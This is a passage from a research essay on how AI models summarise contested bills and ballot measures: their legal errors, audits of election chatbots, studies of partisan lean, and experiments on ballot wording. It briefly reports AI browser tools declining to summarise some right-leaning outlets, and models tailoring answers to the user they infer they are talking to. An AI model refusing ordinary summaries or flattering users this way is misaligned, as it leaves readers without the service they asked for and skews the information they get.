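4. **Lists of changes are complete.** The writer compares the measure with existing law, finds the main changes, and either includes them all or describes the measure in general terms.
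5. **Effects follow from the law.** If an effect depends on a future lawsuit or another vote, the summary says so.
6. **Disputed readings are not stated as fact.** If a clause has two plausible meanings, the summary gives both or keeps to the clause's own words.

A model that has only the measure can't perform checks 1, 2 and 4, because they require the existing law. Check 4 also takes judgement, as the different counts in Idaho show.

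A summary could pass all six and still be slanted. Timmer noted in her dissent that among the arguments printed in Arizona's voter pamphlet, only those against the initiative used terms like "human being" and "unborn child". Her observation suggests a further test, in which a reviewer searches both campaigns' arguments for a summary's main terms and questions any that only one side uses. "Fetus" might fail this test too, since both parties in the case agreed that supporters of abortion rights generally prefer it, so the test may not help a reviewer find a neutral replacement for a slanted term.

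### What a model inherits from official sources

Telling a model to rely on official sources, which BillTrack50 and BallotBot already use, would not always prevent these problems, because an official title may be wrong. A chatbot that repeated Idaho's first "no" statement would have given a woman with a serious but non-fatal condition a false idea of when the state allows abortion. By the time the sponsors saw that statement, on 24 August, it had gone to the printer and to 44 county clerks. The court approved the replacement on 6 September, but a model that had stored the earlier version could have kept repeating it.

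Checking for court rulings would solve only part of the problem. In Ohio, "required to gerrymander" was official ballot wording, and the state's highest court approved it. A chatbot told to trust official wording would have repeated the phrase to anyone who asked what the amendment did, and a user who hadn't seen the ballot might have taken it for the chatbot's own neutral description.

A better instruction would be to work out a measure's effects from the operative text and existing law, and to treat the official title as one more description whose author may favor a side. The chatbot could still quote the title, since voters will see it on the ballot, but it should name the office that wrote it and mention any serious dispute over the wording. For the Ohio measure, it could explain that the Ballot Board called the plan gerrymandering because districts would have to match the parties' shares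 of the vote, and that the amendment's stated purpose was to ban partisan gerrymandering.

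## How often models misstate the law when they shorten it

No published study appears to measure how often current models, when summarizing contested bills, make the mistakes that judges correct in official summaries. That rate would be useful because models write summaries by the thousand, while courts correct official summaries individually, after somebody has sued. The closest evidence is the Congressional Research Service's test, in which under 3% of the output met its standards, but the published results don't separate legal errors from other faults.

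Most of the error rates people quote come from different tasks, which can go wrong in different ways. A model summarising a legal text that the user supplies can drop an exception. A model recalling the law from memory may never have learned the rule. A model answering a voter's question about an election usually searches the web first, and may find last year's deadline. Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) found in *HALOGEN* that the share of false or unsupported facts in GPT-4's output ran from 4% to 86% depending on the task, and that a model's performance on one task poorly predicted its performance on others. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the result is a good reason not to apply an error rate from one task to another.

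### Scores against a reference summary

The best-known collection of bill summaries is BillSum, which Anastassia Kornilova and Vlad Eidelman released in 2019. It pairs about 22,000 bills from Congress with the Congressional Research Service's summaries, and about 1,200 California bills with those of the state's Legislative Counsel. Researchers give a model a bill and compare its summary with the human one, called the reference. In 2019 the usual measure was ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that two texts share.

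Counting shared words can give a summary with a legal error a higher score than an accurate one. Suppose the reference for the invented deposit bill is the accurate 20-word summary: "Landlords must return deposits within 30 days after a tenancy ends, or within 90 days of serving notice of damage." If a model changes "must" to "may", the duty becomes optional, but 19 of the 20 words still match, so the summary scores 95%. The other accurate version contains only 10 of the reference's 20 words, so it scores 50%: "When a tenancy ends, the landlord has 30 days to pay back the deposit. A landlord who serves notice of damage has 90 days from that notice."

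Instead, researchers now often use a judge model, which compares meaning. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) used BillSum this way in *Thomson*, a report on a model built at Thomson Reuters. The ten large models they compared scored between 82.5 and 90.0 out of 100 on legal summarisation. These scores aren't accuracy rates, so an 88 doesn't mean that 12% of the summaries were wrong.

The scores also barely separate strong models from weak ones. Gemma 4 31B, a small open model, scored 89.4, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.3. On a test of longer legal assignments in the same report, Gemma scored 34.2 and Opus 86.9. Summarising may be easier than those assignments, and the scoring may also miss mistakes that a better lawyer would avoid.

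A judge model should detect that "may" contradicts "must", but it can score a summary wrongly if the reference contains an error. If researchers had used the Massachusetts attorney general's summary of the tax petition as the reference, a model that repeated her mistake about capital gains would have scored well, while one that correctly wrote that the tax on most long-term gains would fall might have lost marks. BillSum has also been public for years, so models may have been trained on its reference summaries, which would raise their scores.

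### When experts grade the summaries

Experts who check a summary against the bill itself can find errors that also appear in the reference summary. Staff at the Congressional Research Service did this on a large scale. The legislative information service Legis1 reported that the test produced 3,000 summaries. Under 3% passed, which is fewer than 90. Accuracy was only one of the standards, so the 97% failure rate isn't a rate of legal error. The Service hasn't named the six models it tested.

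FedScoop reported that the Service and the Library of Congress plan to try ChatGPT, Claude, Google's AI, Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot in the 2027 fiscal year, which may provide a better test. The results would be far more useful if the Service published the errors by type.

Lawyers have also graded summaries of court judgments, but only in very small studies. For *Aligning Language Models for Icelandic Legal Text Summarization* (2025), one attorney ranked summaries of 25 rulings, and two other experts ranked five of the same cases to check that they agreed. In *Advantages of Domain Knowledge Injection for Legal Document Summarization* (2026), one law graduate graded 40 summaries of ten Indian judgments, all from models far smaller than the ones behind popular chatbots. *LLM-ReSum* (2026) reports finding no public set of legal summaries with human grades, so it introduces one made from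 30 patents. None of these studies gives an error rate for a current model on a bill.

These studies are more useful for showing what kinds of error to expect. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a set of tests for AI in Korean courts, includes a case in which the Supreme Court held a mortgage contract void because one party had lacked the capacity to make decisions. The court rejected the appeal court's reasoning and sent the case back. One summary wrongly described the Supreme Court as agreeing with the lower court, and a Korean model, A.X 3.1 Light, accepted that summary when asked to assess it. The false details resembled ideas that come up in disputes over capacity, so a reader who hadn't seen the judgment would have little reason to doubt them. Another answer got the direction of the ruling right but left out the evidence for the finding on capacity.

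Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, tested AI tools on a task closer to a journalist's. They collected 300 documents about the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States, 145 of them legal. In the summer of 2025, they asked three tools five questions, ranging from the main arguments for a ban to details of particular court cases. Of the 40 answers, 12 contained at least one hallucination, meaning a statement that the documents didn't support. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini, and 13% for NotebookLM, a Google tool that cites a passage for each claim. The percentages are rough because there were only 40 answers and one person graded them.

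The tools rarely invented names or numbers. More often they added an interpretation, such as a claim about whom a document was written for, or stated someone's opinion as fact. For instance, a senator's view of TikTok's dangers became a plain statement that TikTok was dangerous. The same mistake is easy to make with bills, because many begin with "findings" in which the sponsors explain why the law is needed. If the deposit bill began with a finding that landlords often keep deposits unfairly, a summary that repeated this without attributing it to the sponsors would present one side's argument as fact.

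Exceptions remain hard even for recent models when one exception depends on another. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested whether eight models from two companies could apply statutory rules to given facts. The frontier models made no mistakes on 43 questions about fairly simple eligibility rules, but they did make mistakes when they had to check several conditions and combine them across two or more levels of "unless". The deposit bill has one level, a 30-day limit that applies unless the landlord has served notice of damage. It would have two if a landlord who served the notice late lost the extra time, unless the tenant had caused the delay.

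The rules that each model failed on changed as companies updated the models, so a service that tests its model once can't assume the results still hold after an update. A model that can't work out who falls under a nested exception is unlikely to explain that exception correctly in a sentence, even though applying a rule and summarising it are different tasks.

Across these studies, omissions and unsupported interpretations are more common than invented facts. The studies don't show how often a model changes "shall" to "may" or assigns a duty to the wrong party, because nobody counted those errors separately.

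### Claims that outrun the source

Summaries sometimes state a conclusion more broadly than the source does. This fault matters in law too, but the better figures on it come from medicine and science. Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, checked for it by comparing 4,900 summaries by ten models with the research they summarised. For example, a trial might report that a drug "was effective" in the patients studied, while the summary states that the drug "is effective". DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 broadened conclusions in 26% to 73% of cases. The models' summaries were almost five times as likely as human-written ones to contain such broad claims. Asking for accuracy made the problem worse, and newer models tended to do worse than older ones.

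The equivalent error in law is replacing "landlords" with "businesses", as the faulty summary of the deposit bill did. Statutes usually state their scope more explicitly than scientific articles do, which may make this error less likely. But a request for plain language encourages broad, familiar words, and a law's limits often depend on narrow ones.

It isn't clear whether the latest models still overgeneralise as much. *Faithful by Design* (2026) is more recent and covers AI summaries of clinical trials for different audiences. One person scored 51 of the summaries on six aspects of faithfulness, from 1 (worst) to 3 (best). The lowest average was 1.55, for unsupported claims, compared with 2.29 for factual accuracy. Summaries for patients scored slightly worse on unsupported claims than those for other readers, perhaps because plain language takes more paraphrasing. The scores don't separate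 overbroad conclusions from other unsupported claims.

### Recalling the law from memory

Error rates are much higher when a model has to recall the law from memory. In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) took 100 legal problems that people had posted on Reddit, covering housing, employment, family, and crime and traffic. They asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the models behind popular chatbots in late 2024, about each problem as if it had arisen in Los Angeles, London or Sydney. Each model had to answer the question, cite a specific provision and summarise it. Two lawyers then looked up the provision and compared it with the summary.

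| City | Any error | Major error | Any error, counting only answers that cited a law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 45% | 24% | 50% |
| London | 55% | 37% | 61% |
| Sydney | 61% | 46% | 68% |

The last column is recalculated from the study's counts. In about a tenth of cases, the model answered that no written law applied. Curran and colleagues kept those answers in the total, which lowers the rates in the other columns.

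Some of the minor errors would do a reader no harm. In one example, a tenant in Los Angeles had waited 45 days for a deposit. The model's answer correctly gave California landlords' deadline as 21 days but cited subdivision (g)(1) of the statute instead of (h)(1), which the lawyers marked as a minor hallucination. The major errors matter more. In a Sydney example, the model's answer described a section as covering suspects who fail to appear in court, but that section lets offenders apply to the Supreme Court after losing parole.

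Only 0.5% of the models' answers cited an invented law, so checking that each statute exists would have caught very few of the mistakes.

The pattern within Australia is the most relevant to ballot measures. When the models cited the Fair Work Act, a federal law, they were wrong 39% of the time. They cited the New South Wales law on residential tenancies 32 times and never got it entirely right. Curran and colleagues suggest that models learn less about laws that fewer people write about, though they couldn't inspect the training data to confirm this. If they are right, a model that relies on memory should know more about California's existing law than Idaho's, and its summary of an Idaho measure would be more likely to misstate what the measure changes.

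Giving a model the text of the law reduces false citations but doesn't eliminate them. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) counted false laws and precedents in models' exam answers. With no help, 34.7% of the citations by OpenAI's o3 were false. The figure was 30.8% when the researchers supplied sample answers, and 22.8% when they added the text of the law. The older GPT-4o had a much lower rate, 11.7% without help, but it cited far fewer sources.

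Models have improved since then, and for some of them the gap between scores from memory and scores with the law supplied has narrowed. *NitiBench+* (November 2026) tested models on Thai law, once from memory and once with a search of the statutes in force. With the search, Claude Fable 5.2 went from 7.19 to 7.55 and Gemini 4 Argon from 6.17 to 7.54. Even then, Fable 5.2 cited only 87% of the sections it should have. This kind of omission caused the Massachusetts error over capital gains.

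### Answering voters' questions

Election audits of AI models get the most press coverage but are the least informative about summaries of measures. In an early audit, *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (Angwin, Nelson and Palta, 2024), experts tested five models and found that the models' answers were often inaccurate. Forum AI, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue and States United ran larger audits for the 2026 midterms. Forum AI, a company that evaluates chatbots, described its audit in *Introducing NewsBench*. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a disinformation research group, published *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026).

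| Audit | Answers | Who graded them | Result | Questions about ballot measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum AI | 12,542 on news topics, from four chatbots | Judge models calibrated to experts | About 30% had a factual error | Not specified |
| de la Fuente and colleagues | 900 to ordinary voting questions in English, from six models | Seven analysts, after a first pass by a model | 12% wrong or out of date, 16% incomplete | None |
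| States United | 402 on voting and candidates, from ChatGPT and Google AI | Researchers, using official election websites | None had a factual error | None |

The audits disagree partly because they counted different things. Forum AI asked about the news in general and counted a misattributed quotation or a slightly wrong share price as an error. Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) put the error rate for its election questions at nearly 36%. The most quoted figure, that 90% of election answers were flawed, also counts answers with political bias or poor sources.

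Forum AI found errors in 9% of ChatGPT's answers and 41% of Claude's. But its judge models disagreed with the experts 14% of the time, so a figure as low as 9% may be far from the true rate.

States United's finding of no errors is also weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks. In autumn 2025 its researchers had found errors in 6.9% of Google's answers and 8.2% of ChatGPT's. The following winter they found none, but they had changed the questions and cut the number of states from six to three. Partway through, Google also began to return bare lists of links, which contain no claims that could be wrong. These lists made up at least 79 of the 402 responses. Some of the other answers were accurate but incomplete. When asked who was running for governor, ChatGPT left out at least one declared candidate 89% of the time.

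The Institute's audit is the most useful of the three for this subject because the answers to its questions depended on conditional rules and its analysts counted omissions. The analysts tested the free versions of the models available in June 2026 and chose ten states partly because their rules had recently changed, so the audit probably overstates the national error rate.

Utah's rules for mail ballots gave the clearest example of a dropped exception. Voters there are supposed to write four digits of an identification number on the envelope, but if they forget, officials can check the signature instead. When the researchers asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. Of 36 answers to broader questions about voting by mail, only 9 mentioned the digits, and only 4 of those explained the signature check. The models could evidently find the exception, but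 tended to leave it out when the rule was one detail among many, as every rule is in a short summary of a long measure.

Other errors came from changes in the law. Every model gave at least some users the outdated rule that Pennsylvania could reject a mail ballot just because the voter had misdated the envelope, although a court had ruled otherwise in 2025. All but one gave Arizona's deadline for fixing a mismatched signature as five business days, although a temporary law had changed it to five calendar days. An accurate summary of only the permanent Arizona statute would have contained the same mistake.

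In Spanish, 55% of answers were accurate and complete, compared with 71% in English. Most of the difference came from missing conditions and details, not from false statements. A model translating a ballot summary into Spanish could therefore leave out an exception that appears in the English version.

These results don't show how well a chatbot would explain Proposition 39 or the Massachusetts tax petition. Voting procedures are among the best-documented rules in American law, with official guides for every state, but a new ballot measure may have only its own text, an official summary and two campaigns' arguments.

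### The missing study

A study to fill the gap could start with 100 contested bills and ballot measures from large and small states, all introduced after the models' training had ended. Four current models would summarise each one in 100 words, first from the text alone and then with the existing law it affects. With the official summary of each measure added to these 800, the study would have 900 summaries, the same as the number of answers that Curran and colleagues assessed. Attorneys general also make mistakes, so the official summaries would provide a human error rate to compare with the models'.

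Two lawyers who know the field would list each measure's main changes and exceptions before seeing any summaries. They would then grade the summaries without knowing who or what had written them, and a third lawyer would settle disagreements. Hiding the source may be difficult. In *Summarisation of German Judgments in conjunction with a Class-based Evaluation* (2025), the researchers suspected that their legal reviewers could recognise AI summaries from the style. Editing all the summaries into the same format would help hide the source.

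The lawyers would record each legal error by type: changed legal force, dropped exception, missed cross-reference, wrong scope or party, old law presented as new, or invented content. They would also mark whether the error could change a reader's mind about the measure. To test directly whether models preserve legal force, the researchers could give them copies of some measures with "shall" changed to "may" and see whether the summaries changed too.

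One hundred summaries per model would give only a rough error rate for each. If 10 of them contained a serious error, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 17%. But the four models together would produce 400 summaries without the existing law and 400 with it, which is roughly enough to show whether supplying that law halves a 10% error rate.

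## Whether model summaries lean politically

Readers who see only a few summaries would struggle to notice if a model favoured the same party across thousands of bills. Researchers have looked for a consistent lean in models' summaries of news and parliamentary debates. They have variously found a lean to the left, a lean to the right, a drift towards the centre, and too little centrist content. Nobody appears to have published such a test on bills or ballot measures.

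### Lean in words and lean in selection

A summary can lean through its wording or through the facts it includes, and many tests can't tell these apart. These two summaries of the invented deposit bill give the same facts in different words:

> Landlords must give renters their money back within 30 days after a tenancy ends, or within 90 days of claiming damage.

> Housing providers must refund deposits within 30 days after a tenancy ends, or within 90 days of reporting damage.

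"Their money" emphasizes who owns the deposit, and "claiming" suggests that the damage may not exist. "Housing providers" sounds like a public service, and "reporting" presents the damage as a fact.

The next two summaries differ in selection:

> Landlords who serve no notice of damage would have to return deposits within 30 days. At present they have no deadline.

> Landlords would have to return deposits within 30 days unless they serve notice of damage, in which case the current 90-day deadline would still apply.

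The first sentences are identical, and neither summary contains a loaded word, so a program that counted partisan words would find nothing wrong with either. But a reader who learns that there is currently no deadline has a reason to want the bill, while one who learns about the 90 days sees how much the bill leaves alone, which should reassure landlords.

### News summaries

Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh (2024), in *When Neutral Summaries are not that Neutral*, found a lean towards the Democrats. They gave four models 20,344 news articles about abortion, guns, healthcare, immigration and LGBTQ+ rights. Each model summarised each article three times: once with no political instruction, once from a pro-Democratic viewpoint and once from a pro-Republican one. The researchers then trained classifiers, programs that sort texts into categories, to tell the ordinary summaries from the partisan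 ones. Their index is the difference between two accuracy rates:

index = accuracy at telling Democratic from ordinary − accuracy at telling Republican from ordinary

A negative index means the ordinary summaries were harder to distinguish from the Democratic ones, and so presumably more like them. The average was −2.8 percentage points, and the most extreme result was −9.5, for Google's PaLM 2 on guns. The model Vicuna averaged almost zero.

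The lean is small. The classifiers correctly distinguished ordinary summaries from Democratic ones about 55% of the time and from Republican ones about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models may also have exaggerated more when they wrote as Republicans, which would produce a negative index even if the ordinary summaries were neutral. The index also does not adjust for the articles' own lean, so a faithful summary of a left-leaning article could count as biased.

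Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, dealt with that last problem by balancing the sources. They gave 13 open models sets of articles about the same event, with equal numbers from left, centre and right-leaning outlets. A classifier then estimated how much of each summary leaned left, centre or right. A balanced summary should score about a third for each, but the centre's share ranged from 4% to 22%. Whether the rest leaned mostly left or right depended on the model. Google's Gemma 3 27B scored 66% right, and the smallest version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 scored 54% left.

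Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Left, Right, or Center?*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion about the centre. They asked nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, for short faithful, centrist, left-leaning and right-leaning summaries of 1,000 articles, then used Gemini 3 Pro to label them all. Gemini labelled only 61% of the right-leaning summaries requested from GPT-5 as right-leaning, compared with 83% of those requested from Grok 4. Across all the models, it labelled most of the summaries that missed their target "centre", a pattern the team calls "center-collapse".

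At least part of this collapse probably comes from the judge, Gemini. Its labels for the five commercial models' faithful summaries matched the source articles' labels only 41% to 44% of the time. But it matched only about 47% when labelling full articles in a separate, larger sample, as calculated from the agreement score that Kennedy and colleagues report. The commercial models all tended to label too many articles as centrist, so Gemini would have labelled many summaries as centrist even if they had kept all of the articles' slant.

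*AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) examined 41,331 summaries of 13,777 articles, produced by the summary features in Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet. GPT-5.2 rated the political slant of each article and each summary on the same scale, so every summary could be compared with its own article. About 28% of left-leaning articles and 33% of right-leaning ones got a less slanted summary, and 95% of neutral articles got a neutral one. Edge was less even-handed than the other two, toning down 53% of right-leaning articles and 34% of left-leaning ones.

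Xia and colleagues also rated how favourable each text was to each party. The last column of the table is calculated from their percentages, which are averages across the three browsers.

| Article's stance | Articles | Share toned down | Number toned down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable to Democrats | 752 | 34.9% | About 260 |
| Hostile to Democrats | 2,136 | 33.3% | About 710 |
| Favourable to Republicans | 835 | 41.2% | About 340 |
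| Hostile to Republicans | 4,203 | 22.6% | About 950 |

The browsers were almost twice as likely to tone down an article favourable to Republicans as a hostile one, which a Republican could complain about. They also toned down nearly three times as many hostile articles as favourable ones, as a Democrat could answer, because hostile articles were so much more common to begin with. The Republican has the better case on whether the browsers treat similar articles alike. But the researchers suspect that the gap may come from how the articles express their views. For example, if journalists praise Republicans mainly with adjectives but criticise them mainly by reporting events, a summary that drops adjectives will lose more of the praise.

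The audit also left out two outlets, Breitbart and ZeroHedge, because the browsers consistently declined to summarise their pages. In one example, Comet's message gave access settings as the reason, so the cause may not be political. But a reader of Breitbart, which leans right, would have got no summary, and ratings of finished summaries cannot measure that.

### Framing that the model adds

Models can add slant as well as tone it down. Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, compared 15,499 summaries by 27 systems with the one-sentence summaries that people had written for the same BBC articles. They counted a summary as framed if it pushed readers towards one interpretation through emphasis, omission, evaluative words or blame. In one example, the human summary reported a study's finding that South African shops had sold donkey, water buffalo and goat meat as burgers and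 sausages. A model's summary called this a "growing scandal".

The researchers used votes from three OpenAI models to classify each summary as framed or not, then corrected the totals using 320 summaries that an expert had labelled. The larger models, such as GPT-4, Claude and Llama, often framed more than the human writers did, especially in political news. Smaller models often framed less, but the researchers attributed this partly to poor writing.

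The test recorded only whether framing was present, so these results don't show a lean to either party. The human baseline wasn't neutral, since about 53% of the human summaries of political news also counted as framed. Length may explain a little of the difference, because framed texts averaged 147 words and unframed ones 83. But the study shows that a model can add an interpretation to a fairly plain source, which is a bigger concern for statutes because they are plainer than most news.

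### Whose speeches get left out

Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, studied selection more directly. Five models summarised 50 debates from the European Parliament, containing 1,242 speeches from 2005 and 2006. Another model then extracted everything each summary attributed to each speaker, and the researchers measured how closely this matched the original speech. The speakers' parties are on record, so nobody had to judge whether a sentence sounded left-wing.

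They worked speaker by speaker because the usual similarity scores barely reflect who said what. In a made-up debate about buying doughnuts, a summary that swapped the views of a supporter and an opponent scored 0.72, while a fair paraphrase scored 0.62.

The summaries kept more of what speakers from left-of-centre parties had said than of what other speakers had said. The difference was clearest in summaries by Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The models didn't misquote the other speakers more, so a fact-checker could have approved every sentence and missed the lean.

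The researchers tried two remedies. Telling the models to "give equal attention to all speakers" made no real difference. The other remedy had the model work in steps. It first made notes on each speech under fixed headings, such as the speaker's position, arguments and proposals. It then summarised all the speakers' notes under each heading and combined the results into one summary. This greatly reduced the neglect of people who spoke in the middle of a debate, but the gap between parties remained. With Microsoft's small Phi-4 model, the party gap appeared only with the stepwise method, because the ordinary summaries had left out so many speakers from every party.

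It isn't clear that the models favoured left-wing ideas as such. The party comparison controlled for when people spoke, but not for their language or how concrete their speeches were. The summaries also represented speeches in less widely used languages less well, and a specific proposal is easier to keep in a summary than a general complaint. If left-of-centre members made more specific proposals, a model with no political preference could have produced the same gap.

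Huang and colleagues had mixed results with prompts too. A step-by-step prompt that asked for several viewpoints gave the most consistent improvement. But their fairness prompts led the models to mention fewer of the people and organisations in the source articles. With a bill, a similar prompt could make the summary's tone more balanced but leave out some provisions.

### Why the findings disagree

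| Audit | Baseline | Judge | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vijay and colleagues | The same model's partisan summaries | Classifiers trained on those summaries | Slight Democratic lean |
| Huang and colleagues | Equal shares of left, centre and right | A classifier trained on labelled news | Too little centre; direction varies |
| Kennedy and colleagues | The source article's label, or the slant requested | Gemini 3 Pro | Drift to the centre |
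| Xia and colleagues | The article itself | GPT-5.2 | Less slant, with more pro-Republican stances toned down |
| Pastorino and Moosavi | Human summaries | Three OpenAI models, corrected by experts | More framing from large models; no direction measured |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Each speaker's own speech | A similarity measure | Fuller coverage of left-of-centre speakers |

Differences between the judges probably explain much of the disagreement about centrist content. Both teams used labels from AllSides, an organisation that rates the political lean of news outlets, but Huang's team found too little centrist content and Kennedy's found too much. Huang's result could come from a classifier that rarely labels text "centre", and Kennedy's from a judge that uses the label too readily. The tasks also differed. A model merging several articles may put a left-wing point beside a right-wing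 one, whereas a model shortening one article mostly drops detail.

The baseline matters just as much. If a model faithfully summarises a left-leaning article, Xia's method would record no change, but a method that expects equal shares would record a lean to the left. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) uses another baseline, neutral summaries of 1,018 reports from centrist outlets, which it compares with left- and right-leaning coverage of the same events.

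The models also differ in age and size. Three of the four that Vijay and colleagues tested had about 7 billion parameters, tiny by current standards. Huang and colleagues tested only open models, the largest with 72 billion. Even Xia's browser summaries, which date from February and March 2026, are weak evidence about models released since then. Size doesn't have a simple effect. Gemma leaned further right in its larger versions, while Qwen's largest version moved away from the left.

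Many claims that AI leans left are based on political questionnaires rather than summaries. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) points out that researchers usually measure bias with these questionnaires, which were designed for people, rather than with tasks that people give to models. Questionnaire results can be a poor guide to what a model does with a real proposal. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), models that leaned left on a Swiss questionnaire showed no such lean when they voted on 48 real Swiss referendums. Two of them voted no on 83% to 94% of the proposals, which looks more like a bias against change than a party preference. Voting is a different task from summarising, but a model with that bias might well emphasise a measure's costs and risks in a summary.

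*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) argues that a bias score from a single prompt reflects both the model's own lean and how it adjusts its answer to suit the kind of person it infers the user to be. A model could therefore summarize the same bill differently for a voter who has mentioned a party than for a researcher who hasn't.

Models may also lean more when a task gives them more freedom. In *Fair or Framed?*, seven models wrote 10,850 news articles from lists of opinions, and the articles leaned left even when the opinions were balanced. A model has less freedom to slant a summary, because the source already supplies the content.

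### When accurate words look partisan

Most of these tests depend on a classifier or judge model, which may mistake accurate description for slant. Vijay and colleagues list the words that most distinguished the Democratic summaries from the Republican ones. For abortion, the Democratic words included "right", "reproductive", "women" and "health", and the Republican words included "mother". An accurate summary of Idaho's abortion initiative, the Reproductive Freedom and Privacy Act, could hardly avoid the Democratic words. Replacing "mother" in Idaho's rejected "no" statement with the statute's "pregnant woman" would make the statement more accurate, but a program that counted these words would also score it as less Republican.

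If a classifier learns from articles labelled with their publisher's political rating, a plain weather report from a right-leaning site counts as right-leaning. The classifier may then learn to recognise a site's house style or favourite subjects rather than political slant. In Kennedy's study, the best model matched the label on only 48% of articles, compared with 33% for guessing, so many articles may contain little sign of their outlet's politics.

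Common phrases cause a similar problem. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) checks models' writing for two-word phrases that one party in Congress uses much more than the other. The models used more of the Democratic phrases. But the paper acknowledges that Republicans may use rarer phrases, in which case ordinary English would look somewhat Democratic.

These measures are still useful despite the objection. The same phrase count had a correlation of 0.80 with AllSides' ratings of news outlets, so it does pick up real political differences. A summary can also be slanted even when it accurately repeats a bill's wording, because sponsors choose names like "Reproductive Freedom" partly to win support. A high score is a reason to look more closely at the summary, but it doesn't prove that the model added partisan language.

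Human judges wouldn't settle every case. In a study by Xia and colleagues, two people who rated the same texts agreed on the ideological rating only 79% of the time.

### Changing the sponsor and keeping the text

A better test for bills would be to give a model the deposit bill twice, once with a Democratic sponsor's name at the top and once with a Republican's. Any consistent difference between the summaries would come from the name. Researchers would not have to settle which words are partisan, because a classifier that wrongly counted "tenant" as a Democratic word would make the same mistake with both summaries, and the error would cancel out.

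In the closest published experiment, *Measuring and Mitigating Media Outlet Name Bias in Large Language Models*, Park and Kim (2025) gave models the same news articles with different outlets' names attached, or with none. They measured how positively or negatively the summaries treated the people and organisations in each article. Across five open models, adding an outlet's name changed the negative share by an average of 12 to 16 percentage points and the positive share by 5 to 8. Some of this may be chance, because the models' settings allowed a little random variation between runs. The changes didn't always match the outlet's politics.

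An earlier experiment, *Entity-Based Evaluation of Political Bias in Automatic Summarization* (2023), replaced one politician's name with another's in the same article. Four older models produced consistently different summaries for the two names. The paper does not call these differences "anti-Trump" or anti-conservative, because they may only reflect facts the models have learned about each politician, such as which offices they have held.

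A sponsor's party may help predict whether a bill will pass, but it doesn't change what the bill would do, so it is a weak reason for a summary to differ. A fair test would need many bills from both parties and several summaries of each version of a bill, to separate the effect of the sponsor's name from random variation. It should also record which provisions each summary mentions, because a summary with a neutral tone can still lean politically in what it includes.

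Until somebody runs such a test, the findings on selection probably carry over to bills better than those on wording. A long bill can have dozens of provisions, just as a debate can have dozens of speakers, and a model could neglect the middle of either. Nothing yet shows that it would favour provisions that the left prefers. The toning-down found in news summaries should matter less for bills, because operative text contains few angry or admiring words to remove. Titles and legislative findings are exceptions, since sponsors often write them to persuade. The added framing is harder to predict, because legal text gives a model fewer loaded words to copy but a request for plain language makes it choose new words. It can change "tenant" to "renter", for example, or "shall return" to "must hand back".

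None of the audits gives a figure that applies to a service such as BillTrack50. But as a precaution, a service could already remove sponsors' names and parties before sending a bill to the model. The summary would lose nothing about the law's effect, and the website could still list the sponsors next to it.

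## Whether the wording of a summary changes what readers think and how they vote

The best evidence on whether a political lean in a model's summaries would influence readers comes from ballot measures, because researchers can show people two descriptions of the same measure and compare their answers. Different wording can move support by several percentage points, and a description that leaves out a measure's main effect can move it much further. People who also hear from the campaigns seem to depend less on the description.

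### Two labels for the same measure

Craig Burnett and Vladimir Kogan ran the experiment that most resembles the dispute over Proposition 39's title. *Are Ballot Titles Biased?* (Elmendorf and Spencer, 2013) describes its design and results, drawing on a 2012 draft. A national sample of adults read either a measure's official label or a plausible alternative, then said how they would vote. The measures were California's ban on same-sex marriage, a Colorado measure against abortion and a San Diego school bond. For the marriage ban, the alternative was the title that supporters had used while collecting signatures. The attorney general was responsible for both versions, as with Proposition 39.

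Changing the label moved support by eight points on marriage and on abortion, where most people might be expected to have firm views. It did not change support for the school bond, even though the alternative label mentioned the property tax increase needed to repay the debt. Some participants also saw endorsements from well-known interest groups, which cut the label's effect by about half.

Elmendorf and Spencer warn against applying these figures directly to elections because the sample included people who don't vote, and participants had little or no other information. Real voters may have seen advertisements or talked to friends. But many measures attract little spending from opponents, so voters may not see any endorsement against them.

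Hastings and Cann (2014), in *Ballot Titles and Voter Decision Making on Ballot Questions*, found a larger effect for a marriage measure. About 39% of participants voted yes under the title "Eliminate the Right of Same-Sex Couples to Marry", compared with slightly more than 50% under "Protect Marriage", a difference The Journalist's Resource puts at about 12 points. "Protect Marriage" is more like a campaign slogan than an official title, so an official writing a lawful title probably couldn't shift the vote that much.

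### A label that left out the main change

Leaving out a fact can have a much larger effect than choosing a loaded word. In 1998 Californians passed Proposition 227, which required schools to move most pupils learning English into English-only classes after one year. Proposition 58 repealed that requirement in 2016. Its ballot label began with "English proficiency" and described a requirement the measure would preserve. It mentioned new dual-language programmes but not Proposition 227 or the repeal.

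*Politics and the English Language in California* reports two pre-election polls in which Citrin, Levy and Wong gave registered voters different descriptions of Proposition 58.

| What voters read | Support in September 2016 | Support in October 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| The official label | 68% | 69% |
| A description that mentioned the repeal | 30% | Not tested |
| The repeal and an argument from each side | 38% | 46% |

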